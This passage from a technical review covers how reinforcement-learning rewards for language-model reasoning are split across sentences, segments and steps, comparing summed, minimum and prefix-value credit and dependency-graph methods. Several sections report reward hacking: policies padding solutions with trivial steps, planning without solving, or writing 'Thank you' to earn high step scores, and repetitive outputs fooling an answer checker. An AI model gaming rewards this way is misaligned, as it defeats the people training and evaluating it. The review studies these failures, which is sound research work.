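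| Unit of reward | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard | Characters per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 27.05 | 29.07 | 31.3 | 2,164 |
| Sentence | 25.56 | 32.92 | 32.8 | 2,626 |
| Entropy-based segment | 31.05 | 34.53 | 34.0 | 2,257 |
| Token | 27.82 | 26.46 | 27.2 | 1,940 |

Segment-level rewards did best on every measure. Sentence-level rewards beat whole-response rewards on raw win rate but lost on length-controlled win rate, and they produced the longest answers. The "sentences" here also ended at commas, colons and semicolons, so many were clauses, and the comparison does not cleanly test sentence-level rewards. It also does not directly test reasoning, since Yin and colleagues leave mathematics and code to future work.

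In mathematics, *PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) argues that "Step" markers generalize poorly to models that weren't trained to write them. Its method takes the five tokens with the highest entropy, drops any that fall within ten tokens of an earlier cut, and splits the solution at the rest. A separate process reward model then scores each segment, and the method adds the score to an advantage based on the final answer. Finding the cuts should take little extra compute, because the policy has to compute the token probabilities anyway, but running the process reward model raised the time per training step from 46.8 to 80.8 seconds.

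Ding and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with three ways of cutting its reasoning into segments and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems. Entropy-based cuts reached 64.4% accuracy, equal-length segments 29.8%, and random cuts 2.4%. Ordinary GRPO, without cuts, reached 61.2%. Before this training, the model had scored 49.8% when shown four worked examples, so training with equal-length or random cuts made it less accurate.

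They suggest that a badly placed segment contains both correct and incorrect reasoning. A positive reward then reinforces the errors, and a negative one suppresses the good parts. This is plausible, and is the same problem as in the one-line proof. But equal-length segments also mix good and bad reasoning, so this doesn't explain why they did 27 points better than random segments. Perhaps the process reward model, which was trained on sensible steps, gives erratic scores to fragments that start mid-formula. The experiment also has no version with cuts at blank lines, so it shows that entropy-based boundaries beat deliberately bad ones, but not that they beat the usual ones.

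Five cuts divide a solution of any length into at most six segments. At the maximum length of 2,048 tokens, segments average at least 340 tokens, enough for many steps. Entropy is also an imperfect sign of a new inference. It may be high when a model chooses between "similarly" and "likewise", which doesn't affect the argument, and then stay low through three lines of routine algebra, one of which is wrong. *TRACES* notes that methods relying on a model's internals often cut between equations.

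### Learned steps and syntax trees

Xiong and colleagues address the problem more directly by teaching the policy what a good step is. Under their rules, each step should have one purpose and continuous logic, and a new step begins when the solution enters a new phase, such as checking the answer. They had a 70-billion-parameter model split correct solutions according to these rules and kept only the versions that reproduced the original text exactly. They then trained smaller models to write solutions with the step boundaries included.

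The average number of steps fell from 9.6 to 6.0 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 9.9 to 6.8 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Accuracy hardly changed (from 44.2% to 44.7% for the smaller model, and 73.3% both times for the larger), while solutions became about 4% or 5% longer. Fewer steps also reduce the computation needed for labelling, because Xiong and colleagues sample 16 continuations from each step. For the larger model, this reduced the number of continuations per solution from 158 to about 109, but the labelling still took 14 days on eight A100 chips. All the training examples were correct solutions, which is a weakness because good step boundaries matter most for a reward method when solutions are faulty.

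Code has a structure that prose lacks. A parser turns a program into an abstract syntax tree, in which each node represents a construct and covers a stretch of the text. *AnCoder* (2026), a paper on code generation, gives the example `x = (a + 2) * b`, an assignment that contains a multiplication, which contains an addition. The boundaries are exact and easy to compute, but they are nested, so someone still has to choose a level of the tree.

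*A Survey of Process Reward Models* criticizes "Rigid Segmentation" for this reason. Scoring code after every line adds noise and splits constructs, while scoring once per function loses most of the detail that step-level feedback is meant to provide. According to the survey, a process reward model may penalize a valid partial step just because it was cut at an awkward place. The survey doesn't measure how often this happens, but the loop above shows how it could. Its proposed remedies include separate rewards for lines and blocks, and boundary markers that the model learns to place.

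*DHRCL* (2026), a method for training code models, includes a reward based on syntax-tree units such as assignments, loops and functions. Each unit counts as valid if the parser finds no error inside it, and the reward is Σwᵢvᵢ/Σwᵢ, where vᵢ is 1 for a valid unit and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the unit's length in tokens. An unclosed bracket can therefore invalidate a statement as well as the loop and function around it. But the faulty summing loop would get the maximum value of 1 for this reward, since every line of it parses.

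### Would better segmentation be enough?

One could argue that the mismatch between sentences and reasoning steps is an engineering problem. Where the boundaries fall clearly affects the results, segmenters are improving, and a good enough segmenter would give sentence-level methods proper steps to score. The problem hardly arises in formal proofs, because each tactic is already a step.

Better boundaries would help with the one-line proof and the stranded equation. However, the original five-line proof already has one step per sentence, and its faulty version is still hard to score. A list of segments records their order, but not that S4 relies on S2 and S3 doesn't. Recording that requires something like a dependency graph, which links each step to the steps it uses.

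Dividing a solution into coherent steps does not make each step valid. Xiong and colleagues illustrate their method with a passage that their model keeps together as one coherent step, while splitting at blank lines cuts it into at least five pieces. With z = x + yi, that step simplifies z − i + 2 to (x + 2) + yi, but the correct result is (x + 2) + (y − 1)i.

Judges trained on the same segments can differ greatly in how well they catch errors. Xiong and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter judges on identical segments and labels, then tested them on ProcessBench. The judge that classified each step directly scored 39.7, while the one that learned through reinforcement learning to reason before its verdict scored 61.9. Good boundaries don't guarantee a useful reward either. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying sentence ends, newlines and explicit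 step tags as boundaries without finding a process reward that worked.

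## Joint correctness and rewards that add up

The five-line proof about odd numbers has one step per sentence, and it is valid only if every step it needs is valid. A sentence-level method, however, gives the sentences shares that add up to a score.

### A product and a sum

Let vᵢ be 1 if step i follows from the lines before it and 0 if it doesn't. If all five steps are necessary and the last line is the statement to prove, the proof is valid exactly when

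v₁ × v₂ × v₃ × v₄ × v₅ = 1.

Every factor is 0 or 1, so this product equals the smallest of the five factors. If exactly one step is invalid, the product falls from 1 to 0, while the sum v₁ + … + v₅ falls only from 5 to 4.

The sum still shows whether a five-step proof is valid, since it reaches 5 only when every step is valid. But maximising the average sum can favour a policy that writes fewer valid proofs. Suppose policy A gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It averages 4.5 valid steps, but only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of its proofs are valid. Policy B writes a flawless proof 70% of the time and gets every step wrong otherwise. It averages only 3.5 valid steps, so a reward for valid steps favours A, even though B writes more valid proofs. Longer proofs make the problem worse, because at 90% per step a 20-step proof is valid only 12% of the time.

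S2T-RLHF avoids this mistake because it starts from a score for the whole response. If the reward model gives a faulty proof a suitably low score, the total is right, and the difficulty is in dividing it.

If the faulty version of the proof, in which S2 gives n² − 1 as 4k² + 2k, has an advantage of −1, then with shares of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, the five lines receive −0.1, −0.3, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.1. Training makes all of them less likely, including S1, a good opening, and S3, which is true. Since no share can be negative, S1 can receive at most 0.

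Shapley values, the basis of SCAR, can be negative, but joint correctness makes them uninformative in another way. If the correct proof gets a reward of 1 and every incomplete version gets 0, then adding its five lines in a random order raises the reward from 0 to 1 at the last line, whichever it is. Each line comes last in a fifth of the orders, so each gets 0.2. This is a fair division among five equally necessary lines, but it doesn't show which line was hard or decisive. For the faulty proof, no selection of lines is valid, so every line gets 0. Starting from a corrected proof and swapping in the faulty lines one at a time would put all the blame on S2, but someone would first have to write the corrected proof.

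A preference model gives fragments intermediate scores, so SCAR's actual shares would differ from line to line. The differences would probably reflect how convincing each fragment looks.

### A sum that does find the error

There is a good reply to all this. Any final reward can be written exactly as a starting value plus a sum of changes in prefix value, the policy's probability of success from a given point. Let V₀ be the value of the prompt alone and Vᵢ the value after line i. Once the proof is complete, nothing is left to chance, so V₅ equals the reward R. Then

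R = V₀ + (V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (V₅ − V₄),

because the intermediate values cancel.

Suppose the values for the faulty proof are 0.6, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. The changes are then +0.1, −0.6, 0, −0.1 and 0. The substitution in S1 raises the chance of success from 60% to 70%, and the bad algebra in S2 cuts it to 10%. Some chance remains because the policy might still check its work and correct it. S3 doesn't change that chance, and S4 reduces it to 0. The changes add up to −0.6, which is the final reward of 0 minus the 0.6 expected at the start. S2 gets almost all the blame, and S1 gets a little credit.

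In the correct version, the values might be 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 0.95, 1 and 1. S2 earns +0.2, half of the total gain, because it is the line the policy is most likely to get wrong. The two sets of values are consistent: if the policy gets S2 right three times in four, the average value after S2 is ¾ × 0.9 + ¼ × 0.1 = 0.7, the same as the value before it.

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, prove the general identity that when actions fully determine what happens next, the return equals the starting value plus the sum of the advantages along the way. A random environment needs an extra term for luck. They give the example of a lottery, where the winner's choice of numbers deserves no credit. Text generation doesn't need this term because, as Pan and colleagues note, the next state is the old text with the new token attached. The term would be needed if, for example, the model called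 an outside tool with unpredictable output.

Prefix values also explain why copying one score to every token works, and how uneven shares can make it inaccurate. After S1, the policy succeeds 70% of the time. Relative to the starting value of 0.6, a success has an advantage of 0.4 and a failure −0.6. The average advantage of S1 is therefore 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.1, which equals its change in prefix value, so uniform credit is correct on average, though noisy.

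Now suppose S1 has a share of 0.1 in successful proofs and 0.3 in failed ones. With five sentences of equal length and no clipping or mixing, S2T-RLHF would multiply its advantage by 0.5 in successful proofs and by 1.5 in failed ones. The average becomes 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.6 × 1.5 = −0.13, so training discourages a good first line. Nobody has shown that this happens with real proofs, but it is possible even when the shares are non-negative and add up to 1.

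Addition alone is therefore not the fault. But the identity proves less than it seems to, because it holds for any numbers that end in R. The sequence 0.6, 0.1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0 also adds up correctly, and it blames S1 and S5. Three things separate useful credit from arbitrary credit:

- It depends on the prefix, so that the same sentence can earn different amounts after a sound argument and after a broken one.
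- It can be negative for one line and positive for another in the same response.
- It comes from a source that can tell valid reasoning from invalid reasoning.

S2T-RLHF fails the second condition, and it also fails the third when used with an ordinary preference model. Qiu and colleagues' sentence-level model meets the first two because it takes differences between prefix scores, but it learns those scores from preferences.

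### Reward shaping and return decomposition

Researchers in reinforcement learning worked on this problem long before language models. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards a designer can add without changing which policy is best. Their answer was to choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

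for a move from state s to state s′. Here γ is the discount factor, which shrinks later rewards and equals 1 when there is no discounting. They also proved that any other kind of extra reward may lead to a worse policy, unless one assumes more about the task.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrate the danger with a bicycle. Each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. With a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction, going one step forward and one step back earns 1 point instead of losing 2, so riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm in which this happened. Their simulated bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. A potential fixes the problem because moving back loses exactly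 the bonus that moving forward earned.

For text, suppose γ is 1 and Φ is 0 at the end of the response. The extra rewards over a whole response then add up to −Φ(start). All responses to a prompt start from the same place, so the extra rewards can't change how those responses rank. If Φ is the prefix value, each line's reward becomes Vᵢ − Vᵢ₋₁, except the last line's, which becomes R − V₄. For the faulty proof, the rewards are +0.1, −0.6, 0, −0.1 and 0. Prefix-value credit is therefore a case of potential-based shaping, and a particularly good one. Klassen explains that using the best achievable value as the potential would make all remaining optimal values 0, which would make learning easy.

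Several recent papers build on this idea. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), which concerns proofs for the Lean proof checker, describes an ideal signal that is positive along a valid prefix, negative at the first error and zero afterwards. This is a pattern to aim for, since the true prefix values are unavailable. *SHAPE* (2026) applies the idea to segments of reasoning and makes the discount depend on a segment's length, which also encourages brevity. *TACO* (2026), which trains models to use tools, defines the potential at each point as the correctness of a trial answer given there.

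The theorem's guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged is weaker in these settings. *TACO* acknowledges that normalising rewards within a group, as GRPO does, departs from the theorem's exact conditions. According to *Length Value Model* (2026), the standard guarantee also doesn't apply directly if the potential changes with the policy during training. The policy's own prefix values do change as it learns. They still add up exactly for each response, but that alone doesn't guarantee the same final policy.

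Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2019), in *RUDDER*, redistribute the final reward itself across the episode. They prove that any redistribution that preserves each episode's total reward also preserves the best policies, even if it places the reward badly. The best redistribution gives each action, on average, the difference between its Q-value and the previous action's. The expected future reward is then always zero, so an action can be judged by its average immediate reward. To approximate this, the method trains a network to predict the final return at every point in a sequence and uses the differences between consecutive predictions as rewards. Potential-based shaping leaves the original delayed reward in place, so Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that learning can remain exponentially slow.

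*RUDDER*'s first theorem supports sentence-level rewards by showing that shares used as rewards can't change which policy is best by the response's score, as long as they add up to that score. But it doesn't guarantee that learning from a poor division will be fast. It also doesn't cover S2T-RLHF, which uses its shares to scale advantages. *RUDDER* gives another reason for caution about that method. Measuring how the output responds to a slight change in an action can miss how much the action contributed. Deleting one word from a sentence is such a change.

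### When the total can grow

Shares of a fixed score can't add up to more than that score. Process reward models score each step separately, and the usual training objective adds those scores, so the total isn't capped by a fixed score.

Suppose a process reward model scores the sentences of the faulty proof 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. The 0.1 correctly marks the error, and the scores sum to 3.6. Adding ten harmless sentences, such as "Recall that n is a whole number", each scoring 0.9, raises the sum to 12.6, although the proof is still wrong. A correct proof with five steps at 0.9 totals 4.5, so padding raises the sum far more than fixing the algebra does. If the reward were the minimum score instead of the sum, it would be 0.1 with or without the padding.

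In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems, adding step scores to a reward for the right answer. Each step with a positive score raised the total, so the model learned to write many short steps, eventually consisting of a single word or an emoji. In one example, it was asked for the tenth term of a sequence and collected a total of 146.42, although steps such as "Step ready" scored only 0.12. Accuracy ended up lower than with the right-answer reward alone.

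Their two remedies still add up the step scores. *Clip* replaces each score r with min(r − η, 0), where η is a threshold, so an extra step can never raise the total. With η at 0.9, the faulty proof's scores become 0, −0.8, 0, −0.1 and 0, and the ten harmless sentences add nothing. *Delta* uses the differences between adjacent steps' scores, so most terms cancel and the total stays bounded. Both remedies stabilised training. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) also warns that, in reinforcement learning generally, repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes or delay their end.

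### Replacing the sum with a minimum

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to adding up step rewards. They noticed that researchers using process reward models typically rate each solution by its worst step when choosing among finished solutions, but add up the step rewards in training. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum step reward in training as well.

In ordinary *sum-form* credit, a step's return is the total of its own score and all later ones, with later scores possibly discounted. In *min-form* credit, let w be the position of the worst step. The return of step t is then

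- min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w,
- 0 if t > w.

Steps before the worst one share its score because they led the policy to it. Later steps get no score because they don't affect the minimum.

PURE implements this by rescaling the scores, without changing the rest of the training code. It multiplies each rᵢ by exp(−rᵢ/T)/Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T), a weight that favours low scores, and adds up the results. As the temperature T approaches 0, all the weight goes to the lowest-scoring step. At PURE's setting of 0.1, S2 in the faulty proof gets 99.8% of the weight, and the total is 0.101. Adding ten padding sentences raises the total only to 0.104.

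The table compares four ways of giving credit to the faulty proof. The last two rows use the step scores above, before the algorithm subtracts a baseline.

| Rule | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of an advantage of −1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Changes in prefix value | +0.1 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Sum-form return | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Min-form return | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

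Min-form credit is immune or nearly immune to padding, but it doesn't assign blame very precisely. It treats S1 the same as S2, and on this scale the zeros for S3 to S5 look worse than the 0.1 for the error. PURE's reward model avoids the second problem by giving incorrect steps negative scores.

Cheng and colleagues give a real training example with three planning steps followed by six solving steps. Under sum-form credit, the planning steps have returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solving steps have negative returns, including one that scored 0.90 on its own. The policy therefore learns to plan without solving. Under min-form credit with T set to 1, all nine returns are negative, between −0.05 and −0.32, and the first incorrect step has the lowest. Training still discourages every step, much as a single failure score for the whole response would.

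### What happened in training

Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on the human step labels in PRM800K, then trained three policies on about 8,000 competition problems. The first policy was rewarded using only step scores, the second using only a check of the final answer, and the third using step scores on every problem plus answer checks on a tenth of them. Both policies trained with step scores used min-form credit. The table gives each policy's average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

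| Starting model | Before training | Answer checks only | Step scores only | Step scores and 10% answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Sum-form training on the same step scores collapsed at training step 25, even with answer checks included. By training step 80, accuracy had fallen to around 30%, below the starting model's 39.5%. The min-form runs remained stable over 200 training steps. On one test, MATH-500, runs with step scores reached the same accuracy as runs with answer checks alone in about 30% as many training steps.

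The collapse is strong evidence against adding up raw step scores. The evidence that a minimum is the best replacement is weaker, because it was compared with a plain sum and not with repaired sums such as *Clip* and *Delta*. The best result in the table also depends heavily on AMC23, a test with only 40 problems, where the mixed setup scored 82.5% and the other two scored 60%. Without that test, the three averages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B are within a point of each other, although the mixed setup keeps a lead of about 2.5 points for the other two models. All the scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which tends to inflate results on small tests.

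An exact minimum may not be ideal either. On Qwen2.5-7B, a temperature of 0.1 averaged 45.6%, while both the sharper 0.01 and the softer 1.0 averaged 42.8%.

### Three ways to exploit step scores

Policies found three ways to earn high step scores without solving problems, a failure known as *reward hacking*.

The first was planning without solving, which sum-form credit encouraged. When asked to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, a policy wrote seven steps with headings about identities it could apply, but never calculated the value. None of those steps is false, so a judge that scores each step separately has little to penalize.

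The second was to write everything as a single step, which happened when Cheng and colleagues subtracted an average step score as a baseline once for every step. This penalised responses with more steps. Blank lines marked the step boundaries, so the policy stopped using them. One such response tried to find the median from Q in a triangle with PQ = QR = 34 and PR = 32. It placed the corners so that QR was 32 and got √545, about 23.3, instead of 30. Calculating the baseline per token removed the incentive to use fewer steps.

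In the third, the policy wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model reads from left to right and scores each step without access to what follows, so it treats "Thank you" as an acceptable opening even when the response ends there. This was the most common failure when training relied on step scores alone. In the min-form run it began at training step 270, when the rate of correct answers fell sharply while the step-based reward kept rising. Cheng and colleagues consider this failure inevitable with this type of reward model.

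This failure shows that correctness is more than a minimum over steps, since an empty proof passes by having no invalid step. The product at the start of this section also required the last line to be the statement to prove, but min-form credit does not enforce that condition. Checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems was enough to keep training stable. *Clip* also needs the reward for a right answer, because it gives an empty response its maximum of 0. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that in other work some models pad their solutions with correct but unnecessary steps, while others write extremely few steps.

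Answer checks also have weaknesses. In a run that combined both kinds of reward and doubled the step scores, the policy began producing long, repetitive responses at training step 361, and the answer checker accepted them. Accuracy collapsed by training step 365. Counting such responses as failures hardly helped, because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

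### Solutions that repair their own mistakes

Models that reason at length often correct their own errors. Suppose that after the faulty S2 the policy writes: "Check k = 1: this gives 6, but n² − 1 is 8. The right expression is 4k² + 4k = 4k(k + 1)." The rest of the proof now works. If the correction and every other sound step score 0.9, the minimum is still 0.1. The correction comes after the worst step, so its min-form return is 0.

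Prefix values handle this much better. They might be 0.6, 0.7, 0.1, 0.9, 0.95, 1 and 1, which gives the error −0.6 and the correction +0.8. A min-form policy learns to avoid the error but isn't rewarded for repairing it, even though Cheng and colleagues cite backtracking and checking as habits that improve reasoning. Their mixed setup helps somewhat, because a correct final answer gives credit to every token, including those in the correction, but it does this for only a tenth of the problems.

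A defender of min-form could reply that a finished proof shouldn't contain errors. That is reasonable for a program, where a wrong line still causes harm even if a later comment marks it as a mistake, but less convincing for a chain of reasoning, where the reader can follow the correction and ignore the abandoned line.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, keep the joint view of correctness but allow for repairs. Their model tracks the probability gₜ that the argument contains no unresolved error after step t. For each step it estimates a *break* probability αₜ, that the step spoils a sound argument, and a *repair* probability βₜ, that it mends a broken one. Then

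gₜ = gₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ) + (1 − gₜ₋₁)βₜ, with g₀ = 1.

If repairs are impossible, every βₜ is 0 and gₜ is the product (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αₜ), the probabilistic version of the product for a valid proof. An earlier method, CRM, uses a similar chain of probabilities and in effect treats everything after the first error as invalid. With repairs, the score can recover. If S1 is certainly sound and S2 has a break probability of 0.9, g falls to 0.1. A correction with a repair probability of 0.8 and no risk of breaking anything then raises g to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82.

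Gan and colleagues train the model on step labels where available and on final answers elsewhere. PRM800K's annotators stopped at the first error, so the model presumably learns about repairs mostly from the final answers. Compared with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, an existing process reward model, their method improved results by an average of 5.6% when guiding a search for solutions and 2.1% in reinforcement learning. The two models also differ in size and training data, so these results don't show how much of the gain comes from modelling repairs.

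## Which later steps an error invalidates

Gan and colleagues' model tracks one probability for the whole argument. In the proof about odd numbers, that probability is low after the faulty S2 and stays low through S3, even though nothing is wrong with S3. To treat S3 differently from S4, a reward method needs information about which lines depend on which.

### A proof as a graph

A dependency graph represents each step as a node, with an arrow to every step it helps justify. S1 introduces k, so it has arrows to S2 and S3. S4 needs both S2 and S3, so each has an arrow to S4, which has an arrow to S5. No arrow joins S2 and S3. The arrows from S2 lead to S4 and then S5, so an error in S2 can invalidate only those two steps. Programs have a similar structure, in that a function that returns a wrong value affects only the code that uses the value.

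The graph has no cycles, since a cycle would be circular reasoning. *Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory* (2026) notes that such a graph generally allows several valid orders of steps. Here, S3 could come before S2. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) notes that the graph describes the written reasoning, not whatever process inside the model produced it.

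An arrow from u to v also describes only the proof at hand. As Park (2026) stresses in *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments*, another proof of v might not use u. Plain arrows don't show whether a step needs all of its inputs or just one. Suppose a writer gives two reasons for S3: one of two consecutive numbers is even, and every product of two whole numbers is even. The second reason is false, but the first is enough to support S3. S4 also has two incoming arrows, but it fails if either of its premises does. Park therefore records which inputs an inference needs jointly. *From Sorry to QED* (2026), a paper on completing formal proofs that have gaps, uses a hypergraph, in which a single edge can start from several nodes.

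### Wrong steps, inherited errors and steps that survive

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a step can go wrong. A step has a *native error* if the step itself contains a mistake, such as a miscalculation. It has an *accumulation error* if its logic is valid but at least one of its premises is incorrect.

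Suppose instead that S2 says n² − 1 = 8k(k + 1), and S4 concludes that 16 divides n² − 1. S2 is a native error. S4 is an accumulation error. It follows from S2 and S3, but it is false for n = 3, where n² − 1 is 8. S3 is an independent step and remains valid.

With the original slip, n² − 1 = 4k² + 2k, S4 doesn't follow from its premises, so a strict grader could also call S4 a native error.

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) splits native errors further. In its example, the problem gives x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, but the solution copies the fraction as 3/5. This step is *ungrounded* because it contradicts the problem. The solution then derives 5x = 9x − 20, which is *invalid* because the 20 should be 21. Its conclusion, x = 5, follows from the previous line but is wrong, since the correct answer is 14.

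### The first-error rule

The *first-error rule*, which treats every step from the first mistake onward as wrong, has a practical origin. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) stopped labelling PRM800K solutions at the first incorrect step, partly to keep the cost down. This also made the comparison with outcome labels fairer, because both kinds of label show that a solution contains a mistake and the step labels add only its location. The later steps have no labels, so calling them wrong requires a further assumption.

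The rule is right about the solution as a whole. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines a reasoning graph as containing an error if any node is false or can't be inferred from its parents, so every larger graph that keeps that node also contains the error. People can also check where the first mistake is, whereas the "true" score of an individual step is rarely well defined, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Save the Good Prefix*.

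Liu and colleagues use the rule in reinforcement learning. A process reward model finds the first error in each failed solution. The steps before it, the *good prefix*, get a partial reward α between 0 and 1, and the rest get 0. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each step's reward. Suppose a group contains one correct proof and the faulty five-line proof, with lines of equal length and α = 0.5. The correct proof averages 1 and the faulty one 0.1, so the group averages 0.55. S1 gets 0.5 − 0.55 = −0.05, and S2 to S5 get −0.55 each. Training would still make S1 slightly less likely. For more capable models, the method raises negative values in the good prefix to 0.

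Liu and colleagues found that 88% of 3,000 incorrect rollouts had at least one correct step before the first error, and that this correct prefix averaged 34% of the steps. They also sampled 32 solutions to each of 30 competition problems and continued the correct prefixes of the failed ones. On eight problems where all 32 attempts had failed, at least one prefix led to a correct solution. However, each prefix got 32 new continuations, so a problem could receive up to 1,024 further attempts, which weakens the evidence that the prefixes themselves helped. In training, their method beat both outcome rewards and earlier ways of using process reward models.

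The rule wrongly penalizes a step that comes after the error but doesn't depend on it. In the example, S3 gets the same −0.55 as the bad algebra. If the writer had put S3 before S2, it would have been part of the good prefix and would not have been penalized, even though the proof and the mistake would be the same. The ideal signal for Lean proofs mentioned earlier neither rewards nor penalizes S3.

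Self-correction is a more common problem for the rule. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested three process reward models on solutions with correct final answers, some with no errors and others with errors that were later corrected. The best model accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the self-correcting ones. For the other two, acceptance fell from 93% to 59% and from 79% to 27%.

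Their remedy is a pair of labelling rules. A step that builds on an earlier error is incorrect (*error propagation*), while a step that fixes the error or starts a sound new approach is correct (*error cessation*). A reward model trained on such labels picked a correct solution from 64 candidates on 81.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 77.8% for the next best. Even these rules don't quite cover S3, which doesn't build on S2, correct it or start a new approach.

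How often this matters depends on how the steps are connected. In Mukherjee and colleagues' data, the average solution has 7.3 steps and a longest dependency path of length about 6. Most steps in ordinary maths solutions therefore belong to a single chain of dependencies, where the first-error rule does little harm unless the solution corrects itself. Longer proofs with several lemmas and programs with many functions should have more independent branches.

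### Checking each step against its premises

A *premise-augmented reasoning chain* is a solution in which each step comes with a list of the earlier steps it needs. Mukherjee and colleagues define a step's premises as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, but would not be if any were removed. For S4, that set is S2 and S3.

Their method has three stages:

1. **Find the premises.** A language model reads the solution up to a step and lists that step's premises. An alternative is to ask about each pair of steps separately, but this takes many more queries and also picks up indirect dependencies, such as S1 for S4.
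2. **Look for native errors.** The model checks the step's calculations in isolation, then checks its logic against the premises alone.
3. **Trace accumulation errors.** A search through the graph marks any step that passed both checks but has an incorrect premise.

Finding premises was fairly easy. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, found 96% to 98% of them on four sets of maths problems, although 19% to 30% of the steps it listed weren't premises. Missing a premise does more harm than listing an extra step, because it leaves the checker without information it needs.

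The baseline gave a model all the earlier steps and asked it to classify the current one. The new method raised GPT-4o's accuracy at classifying steps from 68.5% to 79.8% on grade-school problems and from 66.5% to 76.5% on competition problems. But Llama 3.1 8B got worse on competition problems, falling from 60.2% to 54.9%. The table shows the percentage of each kind of step that the model classified correctly in incorrect solutions to grade-school problems.

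| Model and what it sees | Correct steps | Native errors | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | 96.8 | 60.9 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises | 88.8 | 75.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o, all earlier steps | 95.8 | 48.2 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o, premises | 94.2 | 55.1 | 44.9 |

The largest gain is on accumulation errors, which models almost always missed when they read the whole solution. Part of this gain arises because the graph search, instead of the model, assigns that label in the new method. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the benefit of a shorter context. The gain on native errors is better evidence that irrelevant lines distract a checker.

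However, accuracy on correct solutions to competition problems fell from 96.2% to 77.9% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 98.6% to 91.8% for GPT-4o. A reward based on these verdicts would penalize many good steps. The reference labels came from another model, o1-preview. When two of the paper's authors checked 71 samples, they disagreed with 4 of the premise labels and 5 of the error labels.

ARES (You et al.) gets a similar effect without drawing a graph. It goes through the solution in order and checks each step using only earlier claims it has found to be sound. When a claim's soundness is uncertain, ARES includes the claim in some samples and leaves it out of others, then averages the results. If S2 has a 10% chance of being sound and S4 follows only when S2 is available, S4 scores 0.1. S3 doesn't use S2, so it still scores 1.

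ARES achieved an F1 score (a combined measure of missed errors and false alarms) of 90.3% on long artificial chains of reasoning, 27.6 points above the best alternative. On PRMBench's maths solutions, it was no better than asking a model to judge the whole solution at once. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, ARES scored 64.0% and the whole-solution method scored 64.3%. With a smaller model, ARES was 4 points worse.

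### Turning the graph into a reward

Even with better error detection, a training method must still decide how much credit each step gets. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) starts with a responsibility of 1 at the final answer and passes it backward along the arrows. If all arrows count equally, S4 passes half of its responsibility to S2 and half to S3. This split is the same whether S2 is right or wrong. The method aims to discourage redundant steps, so it rewards steps for being useful and relies on the outcome reward for correctness.

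Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, put errors into the calculation. (This is a different group from the one behind S2T-RLHF.) Their method, DARS, lists the conditions that a successful solution must meet, called *predicates*, and links them by prerequisite. A language model, the annotator, reads each finished response and marks three kinds of event:

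- *verification*, when a step establishes a predicate;
- *invalidation*, when a step breaks one;
- *repair*, when a step removes an earlier break. The predicate regains its credit only when a step also verifies it again.

The annotator never assigns a number. A fixed formula does that. If predicate i has unrepaired broken predicates among its direct or indirect prerequisites, let dᵢ be the number of arrows from the nearest one. The predicate's weight is then wᵢ = e^(−λdᵢ), where λ controls how strongly an error reduces the credit for work that depends on it. With no broken prerequisite, the weight is 1. For M predicates, the potential is

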